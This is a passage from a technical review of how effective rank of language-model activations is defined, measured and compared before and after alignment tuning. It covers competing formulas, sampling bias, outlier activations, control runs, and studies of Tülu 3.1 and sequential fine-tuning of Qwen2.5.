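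For any spectrum, $R_\alpha$ never increases as α rises. Altaf (2026) therefore concludes in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that the order of the raw values for one matrix is uninformative, even when its stable rank is far below its entropy rank. Only a comparison with another matrix is informative, and the results of Altaf's comparisons, which use weight updates, differ greatly between measures.

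Two measures fall just outside the Rényi family of the shares p. One counts the directions needed to reach a cut-off of 90 per cent of the variance. The other, the entropy rank on singular values, belongs to the Rényi family of the shares q. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) proves that this entropy rank always lies between the exact rank and the participation ratio. In the example here, the exact rank is 5, the entropy rank is 4.59 and the participation ratio is 2.5.

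*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proves that the stable rank is at most the participation ratio and at least its square root. In the example, the stable rank therefore lies between 1.58 and 2.5. A participation ratio of 100 guarantees a stable rank of at least 10. Neither measure bounds the entropy rank in this way. If one direction holds half the variance and 10,000 equal directions share the rest, the entropy rank is 200, while the participation ratio is just under 4 and the stable rank is 2.

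These differences are easy to miss because each of the following works uses "effective rank", or an abbreviation of it, for a different formula.

| Work | Formula | Value for 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* | Directions holding 95% of the total | 5 |
| Roy and Vetterli | Exponential of entropy, singular values | 4.59 |
| Li and colleagues | Exponential of entropy, covariance eigenvalues | 3.41 |
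| *Differential Functionalism* | Participation ratio | 2.5 |
| *The Geometry of Ignorance* | One divided by the largest share | 1.67 |

### The decay exponent

The last common measure describes how steeply the spectrum falls and does not give a number of directions. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, observed that the covariance eigenvalues of trained image models roughly follow a power law,

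$$\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha},$$

where j is an eigenvalue's position in the ordered list. (This α has nothing to do with the Rényi order.) To estimate it, they plot the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position and fit a straight line. The exponent is the slope with its sign reversed. At α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and at α = 2 it is a hundredth. A larger exponent therefore means a more concentrated spectrum.

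The idea came from neuroscience, where recordings from the visual cortex of mice had shown an exponent near 1. Agrawal and colleagues prove for linear regression that a large exponent slows training, because gradient descent hardly moves along directions with very little variance, and that a small exponent weakens the guarantee of performance on new data. In their experiments, the best image representations had exponents close to 1. But Garrido and colleagues tested their own image models and found no clear link between the exponent and accuracy.

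The exponent has the advantage of not depending on the model's width. With an exponent of exactly 1, the entropy rank is 182 at d = 1,024 and 431 at d = 4,096, although the two spectra have the same shape. Li and colleagues report both measures for language models and found that the models' activation spectra are heavy-tailed.

The exponent can mislead because the fit always returns a slope, even when the spectrum is not a power law. For eigenvalues of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it gives α = 1.06, almost the supposed ideal. But the fitted line predicts 3.96, 1.89, 1.23, 0.91 and 0.72, which badly understates the first eigenvalue and misses the flat tail. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law held well for representations that had not collapsed and failed for those that had, so the exponent is least reliable when there is collapse to detect.

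### When two measures disagree about a change

The measures above give different values for the same matrix. They can also disagree on whether effective rank has risen or fallen, which matters more for rank collapse. For example, suppose that a flat spectrum has ten directions with 10 per cent of the variance each, and a spiked one has one direction with 50 per cent and a hundred others with 0.5 per cent each.

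| Measure | Flat spectrum | Spiked spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 10 | 101 |
| Directions holding 90% | 9 | 81 |
| Entropy rank, singular values | 10 | 89.2 |
| Entropy rank, eigenvalues | 10 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 3.96 |
| Stable rank | 10 | 2 |

If tuning turned the flat spectrum into the spiked one, the entropy rank would double and the participation ratio would fall by 60 per cent. A researcher using the entropy rank would report an expansion, while one using the participation ratio would report a collapse. Both findings would reflect real changes, because the variance would have spread into many new directions and also become concentrated in one.

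The two versions of entropy rank can also contradict each other. If the flat spectrum instead has 40 equal directions, it scores 40 on every measure except the count at 90 per cent. Going from that spectrum to the spiked one lowers the entropy rank from 40 to 20 if it is computed on eigenvalues, but raises it from 40 to 89 if it is computed on singular values. Two papers that both report "RankMe" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model had collapsed.

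Disagreements of this kind are likely wherever spectra have long tails. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies both measures to embeddings of model outputs, gives the same explanation, that entropy is more sensitive to the tail than the participation ratio. In a related case, Garrido and colleagues found that when they ran their image models on datasets other than the training images, the entropy rank dropped by around 50 per cent, while the thresholded rank stayed almost the same. They attribute this to some features being rarer in the new images, which weakened the corresponding directions without removing them.

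Language models show the effect too. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained small GPT-style models with MLP layers of different widths and measured those layers' activations. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, doubling the width multiplied the entropy rank by about 1.6 but the participation ratio by only about 1.2, because the extra width mostly added low-variance directions. With Muon, a newer algorithm, the factors were about 1.9 and 1.8. The choice of algorithm therefore looks more important when measured by participation ratio than by entropy rank.

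### From activations to numbers

The following pseudocode computes all the measures from one activation matrix F, with M rows and d columns.

```
function rank_measures(F, tau = 0.01, first, last):
    F   = F in 64-bit precision, minus the mean of each column
    lam = eigenvalues of (F^T F / M), largest first; negatives -> 0
    p   = lam / sum(lam)                    # shares of variance
    q   = sqrt(lam) / sum(sqrt(lam))        # shares of singular values

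    count    = number of i with sqrt(lam[i]) > tau * sqrt(lam[1])
    k90, k99 = smallest k with p[1] + ... + p[k] >= 0.90, 0.99
    erank_sv = exp(-sum(q * log(q)))        # RankMe, original version
    erank    = exp(-sum(p * log(p)))        # skip shares of zero
    pr       = 1 / sum(p^2)
    stable   = 1 / p[1]
    alpha    = -slope of log(lam[j]) against log(j), j = first ... last

    return all of these, and lam itself
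```

The 64-bit precision matters for directions with small singular values. A singular value ten thousand times smaller than the largest becomes an eigenvalue a hundred million times smaller, which is below the resolution of 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding can also push the smallest eigenvalues slightly below zero, so the code resets them.

Building the covariance matrix takes about Md² multiplications, and finding its eigenvalues takes a small multiple of d³. With 10,000 texts and d = 4,096, this takes at most roughly $10^{12}$ operations per layer. Running a model with 8 billion parameters over the same texts, at 500 tokens each, takes nearly $10^{17}$. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, using the M × M matrix $FF^{\top}/M$ takes less computation and gives the same non-zero eigenvalues.

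Two of the measures don't need the whole spectrum. The participation ratio is the squared trace of the covariance matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the sum of all its squared entries. For the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of the four-text example at the start, that is 10²/(25 + 25 + 9 + 9) ≈ 1.47, which matches the value computed from its nonzero eigenvalues, 8 and 2. Sawada and Goyal use this shortcut during training, in a loss term that encourages LoRA updates to spread over more directions. Stable rank needs only the sum of the squared entries of F and its largest singular value, which takes less computation to find than all the singular values, according to a post on the mathematics blog kexue.fm. These savings matter when a measurement has to run at every training step, but they are no reason to report only one measure when comparing a few checkpoints.

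The most informative measures to report together are the entropy rank on eigenvalues, the participation ratio and the stable rank, because comparing them helps to locate a change. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) already reports all three for the hidden states of a small web-browsing agent trained with reinforcement learning. When the participation ratio and the stable rank fall much further than the entropy rank, one or a few directions have probably grown. When the entropy rank falls and the other two hold steady, the tail has thinned. For example, if the hundred faint directions of the spiked spectrum were reduced to 25 with the same total variance, the entropy rank would halve from 20 to 10, the participation ratio would fall from 3.96 to 3.85, and the stable rank would stay at 2.

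*NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) adds a measure of top-heaviness and a distance between two spectra, which could suit comparisons of checkpoints. Neither replaces the full list of eigenvalues, which is only d numbers per layer and lets readers recompute every measure here, including the version another paper used. Plotting the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes also shows whether a decay exponent makes sense. If the points fall near a straight line, the paper should give the range of positions used in the fit. If they don't, it is better to leave the exponent out.

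## How to measure a model before and after alignment

Each formula for effective rank takes a single activation matrix, so comparing a model before and after alignment requires two matrices, which should differ only because the weights differ. The texts, the formatting, the number of samples or a few enormous values can easily differ too, and any of these differences can make a model look collapsed when tuning has barely changed it.

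### The protocol

1. **Confirm that one checkpoint descends from the other.** Otherwise a difference in pretraining can pass for an effect of tuning. A shared family name proves little. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, surveyed 27 checkpoints. They warn that their contrast between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 is not a strict comparison, because only the Gemma 3 models had instruction tuning. Correlating the weights is a quick check. A tuned model's weight matrices usually stay very close to its parent's, while matrices from separate training runs are nearly uncorrelated. If a developer has released too few checkpoints, rerunning a public recipe can supply more, as Li and colleagues did for the SFT and DPO stages of Tülu 3.

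2. **Fix the probe corpus.** This is the set of texts that every checkpoint will process. A researcher who picks texts after seeing results can nearly always find a collapse somewhere. Li and colleagues used 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 samples with set quotas for mathematics, code, web pages, encyclopedic text and several languages. Web text contains few requests that a model should refuse, so it could miss a narrowing confined to refusals. Separate sets of equal size for web text, ordinary instructions and harmful requests would catch it. None of the texts should come from the tuning data, which the model may have memorised.

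3. **Feed both models identical text.** The token sequences have to match exactly, so it is safest to tokenise once and give both models the same sequence. Some tokenizers add an opening marker automatically, and some chat software inserts a default system prompt. The same rule applies to answers. If each model writes its own, the hidden states will differ because the words differ. One solution is to collect answers from both models and run both sets through both models.

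4. **Treat the chat template as a separate condition.** Each prompt goes through both models twice, once as plain text and once inside the template. Without this step, a change in formatting can look like a change in the model.

5. **Choose last-token or all-token states.** Last-token states give one row per text. All-token states also include the differences within each text, so the two matrices can change in different ways. Software often pads short texts to a common length, and a careless script then records the padding instead of the last real token.

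6. **Record every layer.** Tuning may change only part of the network. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose and fell in much the same way across layers during pretraining, but that doesn't guarantee the same for tuning. Common software also returns the last layer's states after the final normalisation and all the others before it, which can create a jump at the end. With 32 layers, three measures and three sets of texts, there are 288 comparisons, and a few will look striking by chance. The researcher should therefore name the main comparison in advance.

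7. **Report centred and uncentred values.** Together they show whether a fall comes only from a vector shared by all the states. Each checkpoint needs its own average, because subtracting the starting checkpoint's average from both would leave in place any vector that tuning had added. "Centred" is also ambiguous. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, distinguish subtracting each dimension's average over all texts from subtracting each text's average over all dimensions. The results generally differ, and a comparison of how texts vary calls for the average over texts.

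8. **Repeat over text samples and training seeds.** New samples of text show how much the result depends on the choice of texts. New training seeds, which change the order of the data and other random choices, show how much it depends on luck during tuning. Li and colleagues used five seeds for their own SFT runs on a model with 1 billion parameters. A pair downloaded from a developer is a single run, so it can reveal what happened to that model but not what the tuning method usually does.

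### Plain text and the chat template

A chat template normally ends each prompt with the same few markers, so every row in a matrix of last-token states comes from the same token. Plain texts end in many different words. Because a hidden state depends partly on its own token, the template can make the rows more alike without any tuning.

The following effective ranks are invented.

| Format | Starting checkpoint | Tuned model | Change |
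|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 400 | 380 | −5% |
| Chat template | 150 | 120 | −20% |

A researcher who gave the starting checkpoint plain text and the tuned model templated text would report a 70 per cent fall, from 400 to 120, but most of that fall would come from the difference in format.

The two matched comparisons can still disagree, as they do here. People use the tuned model with the template, but the starting checkpoint may never have seen the template's markers, so its states in that format are hard to interpret. Part of the 20 per cent fall could come from the tuned model having learned what the markers mean. A third format, with "Question:" before each prompt and "Answer:" after it, helps to separate these effects because it gives every text the same ending in words that both models know from pretraining. If the fall also appears in this format, unfamiliar markers do not explain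 it. Studies of how tuning shifts activations need the same control.

### Why too few texts lower the number

Suppose that hidden states vary independently in all d dimensions, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in each. The true participation ratio is then d. A researcher who estimates it from n texts will get a lower value, and a short calculation gives the size of the error.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the sampled states and $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$ their covariance matrix. The participation ratio is the squared trace of C divided by the trace of C². The trace of C is the average squared length of a state, which is about d. For C²,

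$$\mathrm{tr}(C^2) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(x_i \cdot x_j)^2.$$

This sum runs over all n² pairs of texts. For two different texts, the squared dot product averages d. But n of the pairs match a text with itself, and there the dot product is the squared length of the state, about d, so its square is about d². When n is large, these contributions add up to

$$\mathrm{tr}(C^2) \approx d + \frac{d^2}{n}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} \approx \frac{d^2}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{nd}{n+d}.$$

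The error comes entirely from pairing each text with itself. Entropy rank is also too low. For normally distributed states, a standard result on random matrices gives a value near $s\,e^{-s/2m}$, where s is the smaller of n and d and m is the larger.

| Texts (d = 4,096) | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 804 | 885 |
| 10,000 | 2,906 | 3,337 |
| 100,000 | 3,935 | 4,013 |
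| No limit | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Real spectra are far from flat, which makes the problem smaller. Chun and colleagues derive a more general rule for states of similar length. When every dimension of the model is available, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}.$$

If the true participation ratio is 100, the estimate is about 91 from 1,000 texts and 99 from 10,000. The bias is therefore minor when the true value is small compared with the number of texts.

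Measuring the participation ratio on a limited number of texts biases it downward, which can distort a comparison between checkpoints. If tuning leaves the true value at 1,000, but the researcher uses 10,000 texts for the starting checkpoint and 1,000 for the tuned model, the measured value falls by 45 per cent, from 909 to 500. Using equal numbers of texts prevents this false drop, but the bias can still make a real drop look smaller. If tuning halves the true value from 2,000 to 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts gives 667 and 500, a fall of only 25 per cent.

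Subtracting 1/n from the reciprocal of the measured value corrects the estimate when the states have similar lengths. Chun and colleagues' correction requires much weaker assumptions. It leaves out the self-pairs by averaging only over distinct texts. They tested it on the pretrained Llama 3 model with 4,096 dimensions, using the last-token states of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the usual estimate fell while the corrected one stayed almost constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low in every layer, although it still showed the overall rise and fall from layer to layer.

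This correction works only for the participation ratio. For entropy rank, a researcher can recompute the value on increasingly large samples and check whether it levels off. If it is still rising at the full sample size, it reflects the size of the sample more than the model.

Sampling can also raise the participation ratio when each row is an average. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a row is the average state of one token over a set of contexts. Each average contains random error spread roughly evenly over all d dimensions. If the true states vary in only ten directions with a variance of 1, and the error adds 0.01 to the variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 245. Comparing models doesn't cancel the error, because the variance that causes it differed by a factor of 700 between training runs and was larger in better models. The remedy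 is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately and compute the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they cancel on average.

### Many tokens are not many texts

Recording every token produces many rows, but they aren't independent. Tokens from one text share a subject, a language and a style, and each later token draws on the same earlier ones through attention. With 500 tokens from each of 1,000 texts, the matrix has half a million rows. For a flat spectrum, the formula nd/(n + d) gives a participation ratio of 4,063 out of 4,096, but only if the rows are independent. If all 500 states of each text were identical, the matrix would contain only 1,000 distinct rows, and the participation ratio would be 804. Real tokens fall somewhere between these extremes, and the number of rows is not enough to tell where.

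Jha and Reagen place all the tokens of a batch in one matrix and treat each as an independent sample. They argue that using every token gives exact statistics instead of estimates. The statistics are exact for that batch, but this doesn't show how much they would change with a new batch of texts. In deeper layers of their models, the capacity of the MLP shifted towards later tokens. This suggests that position matters, so long texts may give a different effective rank from short ones.

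To measure variety across texts, it is better to sample one token's state from each of many texts. The token can be the last one or one at a random position, as long as it is the same for both checkpoints. The states of all tokens are suitable for measuring variation within texts, but the sample size for judging uncertainty is still closer to the number of texts than to the number of tokens.

The bootstrap, the usual way to put error bars on such a number, works badly here because it draws a new sample of the same size from the original texts and allows repeats. The repeats create about n extra self-pairs, which doubles the bias. In the flat example with 1,000 texts, the bootstrap values would centre on about 446, compared with 804 for the original sample. Splitting the texts into non-overlapping sets avoids this problem. With 10,000 texts, a researcher could compute the ratio of tuned to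 starting effective rank in five sets of 2,000 and report how much the ratio varies. Taking the ratio within each set is important because an unusual set of texts will often move both models' effective ranks in the same direction.

### Extreme activations

A few enormous values can dominate the result even with plenty of data. Suppose that 1,000 directions have a variance of 1 and one more has a variance of 1,000. The participation ratio is

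$$\frac{(1{,}000 + 1{,}000)^2}{1{,}000^2 + 1{,}000} \approx 4.0.$$

Without the large direction it would be 1,000. The entropy rank is 63, which is also a poor description of the other thousand directions.

In some real models, the variance is more concentrated than this. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded the hidden states of English words in 19 models and counted how many principal components, the directions of greatest variance, were needed to account for 90 per cent of the variance.

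| Pretrained model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

In GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single component holds at least 90 per cent of the variance halfway through the network, even before alignment tuning. The number of components needed to reach 90 per cent is therefore already 1, and it is still 1 in the tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because this count can't fall below 1, it can't detect a collapse at this layer.

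The other directions still carry information. A linear probe halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with 96 per cent accuracy. Li and Subramani link the low counts to outlier dimensions, which are individual entries of the hidden state with very large values. Activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with maxima of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2.

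The figure for Llama is surprising because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an enormous hidden state in Llama 3 8B too. The choice of tokens probably explains the difference. In Llama the huge values occur on the marker that opens the text, but Li and Subramani recorded only words. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't add such a marker by default, so the huge values can occur on the first word of a sentence instead. Half of the English sentences had five words or fewer, so first words must have made up a good part of the data. If this explanation is right, adding or omitting one token at the start of each text could change the measured rank from one to hundreds.

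Centring removes a huge value only if it appears in every row. Suppose a model has 1,536 dimensions, and one of them is 8,000 at the first token of each 500-token text and zero elsewhere. Centring subtracts that dimension's mean, which is only 16, and leaves its variance at about 128,000. If each of the other dimensions has a variance of 1, that dimension holds 98.8 per cent of the total variance, and the participation ratio is 1.02. Recording only the last token of each text would exclude the value.

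To see whether alignment changes these extremes, Chen and colleagues measured the largest absolute activation on their 5,000 texts in three sizes of Qwen2.5, before and after instruction tuning.

| Qwen2.5 | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7,968 | 7,968 |
| 7B | 13,248 | 13,312 |
| 32B | 30,848 | 22,144 |

The peaks in the middle layers hardly moved, and most of the change came in late layers. At 7B the difference is half a per cent, which is too small to mean much. When Chen and colleagues repeated their measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts, one model's peak varied by about 10 per cent. The 28 per cent fall at 32B is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one pair of models, and the instruct models combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning.

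These results are for maximum values, not variances, so we can't tell from them how the effective rank changed. They do show that it could change for an uninteresting reason. In the example with one large direction, shrinking that direction's values by the same 28 per cent would cut its variance from 1,000 to about 515. The participation ratio would more than double, from 4.0 to 8.6, even though the other thousand directions were unchanged. If one extreme value grew instead, the participation ratio would fall, which would be just as misleading if read as a collapse.

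The best solution is to report each result in three forms:

- with all the recorded states;
- without the token positions that carry extreme values, dropping the same positions for both models;
- without the strongest directions, dropping the same number from each model.

To drop the strongest directions, a researcher can delete the largest eigenvalues and recompute the shares without running the model again. Deleting outlier dimensions instead gives a result that depends on the axes in which the model stores its states. In either case, the researcher should set the rule using only the starting checkpoint and then apply it to both models.

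The untrimmed result has to stay in the report because tuning may have created the dominant direction. Suppose a model starts with 1,001 directions, each with variance 1, and tuning raises the variance of one to 1,000. The participation ratio falls from 1,001 to about 4, but without the strongest direction it is 1,000 both before and after. One direction grew, and the relative variances of the rest did not change. Reporting only the trimmed result would hide this change, while reporting only the untrimmed result would make it look like a general collapse. If both fell sharply, the narrowing would extend beyond a single direction.

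### Two controls

Even if the measurements are sound and the effective rank has fallen by 25 per cent, preference data might not be the cause, since any change to the weights changes the hidden states.

A noise baseline tests whether the direction of the weight changes matters, or only their size. For each weight matrix, the researcher measures the size of the update (the difference between the tuned and starting weights) and adds random noise of the same size to the starting checkpoint. Running the same texts through the noisy model gives the baseline. If ten noisy copies lose between 20 and 30 per cent of their effective rank, a 25 per cent fall after tuning is not evidence of an effect specific to alignment. This baseline is rather lenient, because random noise spreads over all directions while a real update may concentrate in a few. A stricter version keeps the singular values of the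 real update and randomises only its directions. Altaf argues for a noise baseline in the related study of weight updates, where controlled experiments are more advanced.

The other control is an equal amount of tuning on data without alignment content. Further training can change activations on its own. Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation in Ling-mini rose from 7,648 to 10,240 as pretraining went from 5 trillion to 20 trillion tokens. A control run should therefore begin from the same checkpoint and use the same number of steps, batch size, learning rate and, where relevant, LoRA rank. The right data depend on the method:

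- For SFT, the control can train on encyclopedia passages of matching length, placed in the same chat template.
- For DPO, it can use the same pairs with the "chosen" and "rejected" labels swapped in a random half of them. The model sees the same texts and the same loss, but the labels no longer express a consistent preference.
- For RLHF, it can shuffle the rewards among the answers.

If the effective rank falls from 400 to 300 after alignment tuning and from 400 to 320 in the control run, most of the 25 per cent fall comes from training in general. The aligned model is only 6 per cent below the control. However, the control's weights may move less over the same number of steps, because shuffled labels pull them in conflicting directions. The researcher should report the size of the weight update in each run and, if the sizes differ greatly, also compare the runs at points where they match.

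### What a report must state

Readers can interpret or repeat a before-and-after measurement only if the report gives:

- the exact versions of both checkpoints and every training stage between them;
- the source, number, length and language of the texts, any overlap with the tuning data, and who or what wrote the answers;
- the format of the input, including any opening marker, system prompt and chat template;
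- the token positions recorded and the number of rows from each text;
- the layers, and whether the states come from before or after normalisation;
- the centring, and the results with and without it;
- the formula for effective rank, whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, and any correction for sample size;
- the numerical precision of the model and of the calculation;
- the results with and without extreme positions and dominant directions, and the rule for choosing them;
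- the variation across separate sets of texts and the number of training seeds;
- the results of both controls, with the size of each weight update;
- the full list of eigenvalues for each checkpoint and layer.

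## What activation measurements have found

Only a few studies compare a language model's activations before and after tuning, and their results conflict. Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO in one model and fell at every stage of SFT in another. No study reports results for both controls needed to separate the effect of alignment content from the effect of further training.

### Tülu 3.1, stage by stage

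The clearest evidence on separate training stages comes from Li and colleagues, who followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built from Llama 3.1 8B, through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. At intermediate checkpoints in each stage, they computed the effective rank of the last token's hidden states in the last layer. It rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. The decay exponent moved the opposite way, which is consistent with variance spreading over more directions during the first two stages and concentrating in fewer during RLVR.

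Each checkpoint was trained from the one before it, so differences in pretraining can't explain these changes. But Li and colleagues plot the trend without giving values for any stage, so the size of the changes is unclear. They also don't name the texts they used to measure these changes, though they name the web texts used for their pretraining curves. They showed that the pretraining pattern held across sample sizes, text lengths and datasets, but they report no such checks for tuning.

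The researchers suspect that the rise in rank during SFT reflects memorisation of individual instructions. To test this, they took copies of OLMo-2 1B from successive points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on about 161,000 dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset. Copies with more pretraining reached a lower loss on held-out dialogues from that dataset, but their loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions, levelled off or rose slightly. The researchers also fine-tuned each copy on AlpacaFarm and had a judge model compare the two versions' answers. The Helpful-Harmless version's win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining went on, so the choice of tuning data came to matter more. Because these experiments compare models that already differed before SFT, in rank and in much else, they don't show that a rise in rank during SFT causes memorisation.

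For the rise during DPO, Li and colleagues draw an analogy with contrastive learning, a way of training image models. In SimCLR, a well-known version, the model sees two altered copies of each image, and the loss rewards it for giving those copies similar vectors and other images different ones. If every image got the same vector, the loss would stay high. Training therefore pushes the vectors apart, and earlier work on image models found that the complexity of their representations grows as a result. Let $r_c$ and $r_r$ stand for β times the log-probability ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Then the DPO loss is

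$$-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) = -\log\frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}}.$$

The right-hand side has the form of a contrastive loss with one positive example and one negative.

The algebra is exact, but it doesn't show that DPO spreads hidden states out. SimCLR scores two images by the similarity of their vectors, so its loss acts directly on the distances between representations. DPO scores answers by their probabilities and compares only answers to the same prompt. A reward model trains on a loss of the same form, and its linear layer computes the score from a single direction in the final hidden state. Training could lower that loss by stretching hidden states along this direction, which would reduce their effective rank. The contrastive form is therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in effective rank, and the measured rise is better established than the explanation for it.

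A toy model in the same paper suggests that the data may decide the direction of change. Li and colleagues replace the transformer with a linear map followed by a linear classifier. They derive that each singular value of the representation matrix changes at a rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i,$$

where η is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures (up to sign) the prediction error that remains along that direction. Suppose the singular values are 2 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. If the remaining error lies along the weaker direction and its singular value grows by half, the effective rank rises to 1.92. If the stronger direction grows by half instead, it falls to 1.38. By this logic, varied instructions that depend on faint distinctions could expand the hidden states while a narrow dataset contracts them, even with the same loss. This is speculative for real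 SFT, because the derivation assumes a linear model in which learning one example doesn't affect another.

The only fall in the series came from RLVR, which is not preference tuning. It coincided with a drop in the number of mathematics problems the model could solve when allowed hundreds of attempts.

### Four rounds of supervised fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues tuned small open models through sequences of training stages and found that effective rank fell during SFT. Their 12,000 probe texts each pair a prompt with a fixed reference answer and are split equally among general instructions, mathematics, code, safety and refusals, long reasoning, and factual text. The rows of the activation matrix are tokens sampled from these texts. They used Li and colleagues' formula for effective rank, divided by d, so a value of 1 would mean equal variance in every direction.

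The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last row shows the model after a short extra round of training on general instructions, which Liu and colleagues call a refresh.

| Checkpoint | Effective rank ÷ d | Average cosine similarity | Output entropy | Overlap with earlier LoRA updates | Future-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.34 | – | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | 0.10 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 69.4 |
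| Mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 0.32 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | 0.15 | 3.74 | 0.39 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | 0.19 | 3.21 | 0.51 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | 0.64 | 0.14 | 3.67 | 0.38 | 65.2 |

Effective rank fell by 22 per cent over the four stages, from about 1,137 directions to 891 out of a possible 1,536, so even the last model before the refresh spread its variance widely. The mathematics and safety stages each lowered the normalised value by 0.05, so these figures don't show an effect specific to safety tuning. Safety also came last, and its effect may depend on the stages before it. Liu and colleagues planned a chain with safety first but report no effective ranks for it in their text or tables.

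A combined collapse index reported for four models mixes rank with cosine similarity, LoRA overlap and other measures. In every model, the index was highest for safety data and lowest for code. The values were 0.50 and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.41 and 0.28 for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Because the index mixes these measures, we can't tell from it how much rank itself changed.

The future-task score is meant to measure whether a model can still learn. Liu and colleagues gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a task that had not appeared in the chain, then tested it on that task. The score fell from 71.0 to 60.7, then recovered to 65.2 after the refresh. The score on the skill being trained rose from 54.2 to 70.1, with a small dip at the code stage. Each stage has its own target skill, so 54.2 and 70.1 may not be on the same scale.

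Across the six checkpoints, the correlation between effective rank and the future-task score is 0.99, but average cosine similarity and output entropy track the score just as closely. The refresh also returned the model to roughly its level after the code stage on every measure. The table therefore can't show which of these changes, if any, made later learning harder.

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to suspect that a loss of rank makes new tasks harder to learn, but their argument has a gap. If successive updates keep adding variance along the same few directions, those directions come to dominate and the participation ratio falls. If a future task depends on some other direction $v$, along which the hidden states have variance $\sigma_v^2$, the number of examples needed to learn it grows roughly as $1/\sigma_v^2$. But adding variance along other directions leaves $\sigma_v^2$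 unchanged, so the argument doesn't show that these updates increase the number of examples needed.

The argument about the speed of gradient descent is more convincing. When a linear layer learns from hidden states by plain gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue limits the safe step size. If that eigenvalue grows tenfold and $\sigma_v^2$ stays the same, learning along v takes about ten times as many steps. With a fixed number of training steps, the model could fail to learn the task even though its hidden states still contain all the information the task requires.

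**Remedies.** Liu and colleagues tried several ways to limit the narrowing besides the refresh. Replay mixes 5, 10 or 20 per cent of general or earlier data into each stage. For LoRA, a penalty discourages new updates from reusing the directions of earlier ones. Another penalty acts on the hidden states directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(\tilde h_i, \tilde h_j),$$

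where $\tilde h_1, \dots, \tilde h_m$ are the centred hidden states in a batch. For states of equal length, this is an estimate of one divided by the participation ratio, without the self-pairs that bias the usual calculation. Training with it should raise the participation ratio almost by construction. Only behaviour, such as the target and future-task scores, could show that the penalty did any good.

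Of these remedies, only the refresh has numerical results for individual stages in the text or tables, and those results omit the target score. Without that score, we can't tell whether the refresh undid some of the safety training when it improved future learning. General instructions could also help with a new task for reasons unrelated to rank.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and nearly all the tuning used LoRA. The table of stages doesn't identify the layer measured or include confidence intervals, although Liu and colleagues say they used three seeds for core runs. They also list checks using full fine-tuning, shuffled labels, adapters that change nothing and an equal amount of general SFT, but report no results for these in the text or tables. One table pairs each concern with an "expected interpretation" instead of a finding.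 They say DPO-style tuning makes hidden states point in more similar directions, but report no effective rank for it.

The starting value of 0.74 is surprisingly high. Eigenvalues that fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would give about 0.15 at this width. Li and Subramani's component counts for the same base model imply at most 0.74 in the first layer, 0.002 in the middle layer and 0.44 in the last. They used English sentences, and a mixture with code and mathematics could vary in more directions. Still, Liu and colleagues say that the collapse was strongest in middle and late layers, and those layers seem unlikely to start at 0.74 unless the extreme values that dominate Qwen's activations were left out.

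### Eight base models and their tuned versions

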